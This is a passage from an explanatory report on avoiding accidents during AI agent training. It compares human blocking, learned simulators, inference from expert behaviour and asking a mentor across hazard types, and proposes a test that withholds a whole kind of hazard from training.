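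| Sudden, such as dropping a cup | High if there is time to block: the Blocker stopped every shot at the barriers in Space Invaders (experiment) | Low: a model that scores pictures detects nothing until the cup falls (argument) | Partial: it works only if letting go would have saved the expert effort (argument) | Partial: the agent asks unless it has seen the mentor let go somewhere similar (argument) |
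| New combination of familiar parts, such as scissors in a laptop | Low: the Road Runner Blocker missed deaths in an unusual corner (experiment) | Partial: a simulator can show the scene (experiment), and people can label it if somebody thinks to create it (argument) | Low: the method only varies recorded situations (argument) | Low: some agents in CoinRun asked only after a mistake (experiment) |
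| Unfamiliar physics, such as slippery ground | Low once the person leaves: the Blocker has no examples (argument) | Low: a driving simulator without crash training could not generate a crash (experiment) | Low: the method predicts the wrong result for each variation (argument) | Partial: an alarm based on prediction errors worked on slippery ground, though it steered the car instead of asking (experiment) |
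| Danger that people cannot recognise | Low: nobody blocks it, so it gets no label (argument) | Low: people label it safe (argument) | Partial: experts may avoid it out of habit (argument) | Partial: a mentor can act safely without knowing why (argument) |

In Space Invaders, the screen looks normal just before the player shoots a barrier, and only the command to fire makes the situation dangerous. Blocking worked well there, but Saunders and colleagues had slowed the game down enough for a person to react. A robot's gripper may open too quickly for that.

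Inference and asking have an advantage with dangers that people cannot recognise, because both methods rely on what people do rather than what they notice. A cleaner may always rinse a bucket between two products because a supervisor said so, without knowing that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. Rinsing takes time, so an agent could infer that there is a reason for it. Neither method helps if the danger is so new that people have no habit of avoiding it. Asking also fails when the mentor's behaviour is too complicated to learn from a few answers, as Plaut and colleagues proved.

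Combining methods should raise coverage, but by less than if their misses were independent. A Blocker and a rule for asking that each miss 10% of dangers would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent. But if both miss the same staircases because those staircases look like corridors, together they still miss 10%.

### Withholding a whole kind of hazard

A direct test of coverage would leave a whole kind of hazard out of training, then check whether the agent can handle it. A physics simulator could take the place of the real world so that nobody gets hurt. Suppose it contains twelve kinds of hazard, such as stairs, wet floors and hot pans. For each kind in turn, researchers would:

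1. Remove every example from the recordings that train the learned simulator, from the human labels, and from the data they use to choose settings.
2. Train the method from scratch on the other eleven kinds.
3. Put the agent in scenes with the missing hazard, and place a reward beyond the hazard in some of them so that the agent has a reason to take the risk.
4. Count how often the agent avoids the hazard or gets help in time, and how often it reacts the same way to something harmless, such as stairs painted on a flat floor.

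Each kind of hazard counts as one trial here, regardless of how many episodes it appears in. A method that handled all twelve kinds could still fail on up to 22% of similar kinds, because a method with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance (0.78¹²) of handling all twelve. This bound assumes that the twelve are a fair sample of the hazards the agent will meet.

For invented trajectories, researchers could repeat the test with the hazard restored to the simulator's recordings but not to the labels. If the robot then recognises stairs, the simulator caused the earlier failure and needs better recordings. If it still fails, probably either nobody labelled the stairs or the reward model did not generalise to them. For blocking and asking, researchers would keep the hazard out of the period when a person supervises or advises the agent.

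Earlier experiments withheld less than this. Reddy and colleagues withheld no digits from their image generator, and Rahtz and colleagues withheld recorded falls but not close views of the edge.

Training the twelve simulators for this test would take nearly six months on the hardware used in the arena study, where each simulator took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. It would also be hard to withhold a hazard such as a staircase from a model that has already learned from internet video, where staircases are common. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing hazards, such as a floor tile that behaves unlike any real material.

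They would also have to decide what counts as a separate kind of hazard. A robot that has learned about cliff edges may recognise stairs because both are drops, which is useful but weaker evidence than recognising a hot pan. The test would show how well a method copes with dangers that are new to the agent, but it can include only hazards that somebody has thought of, and the agent may later meet others.
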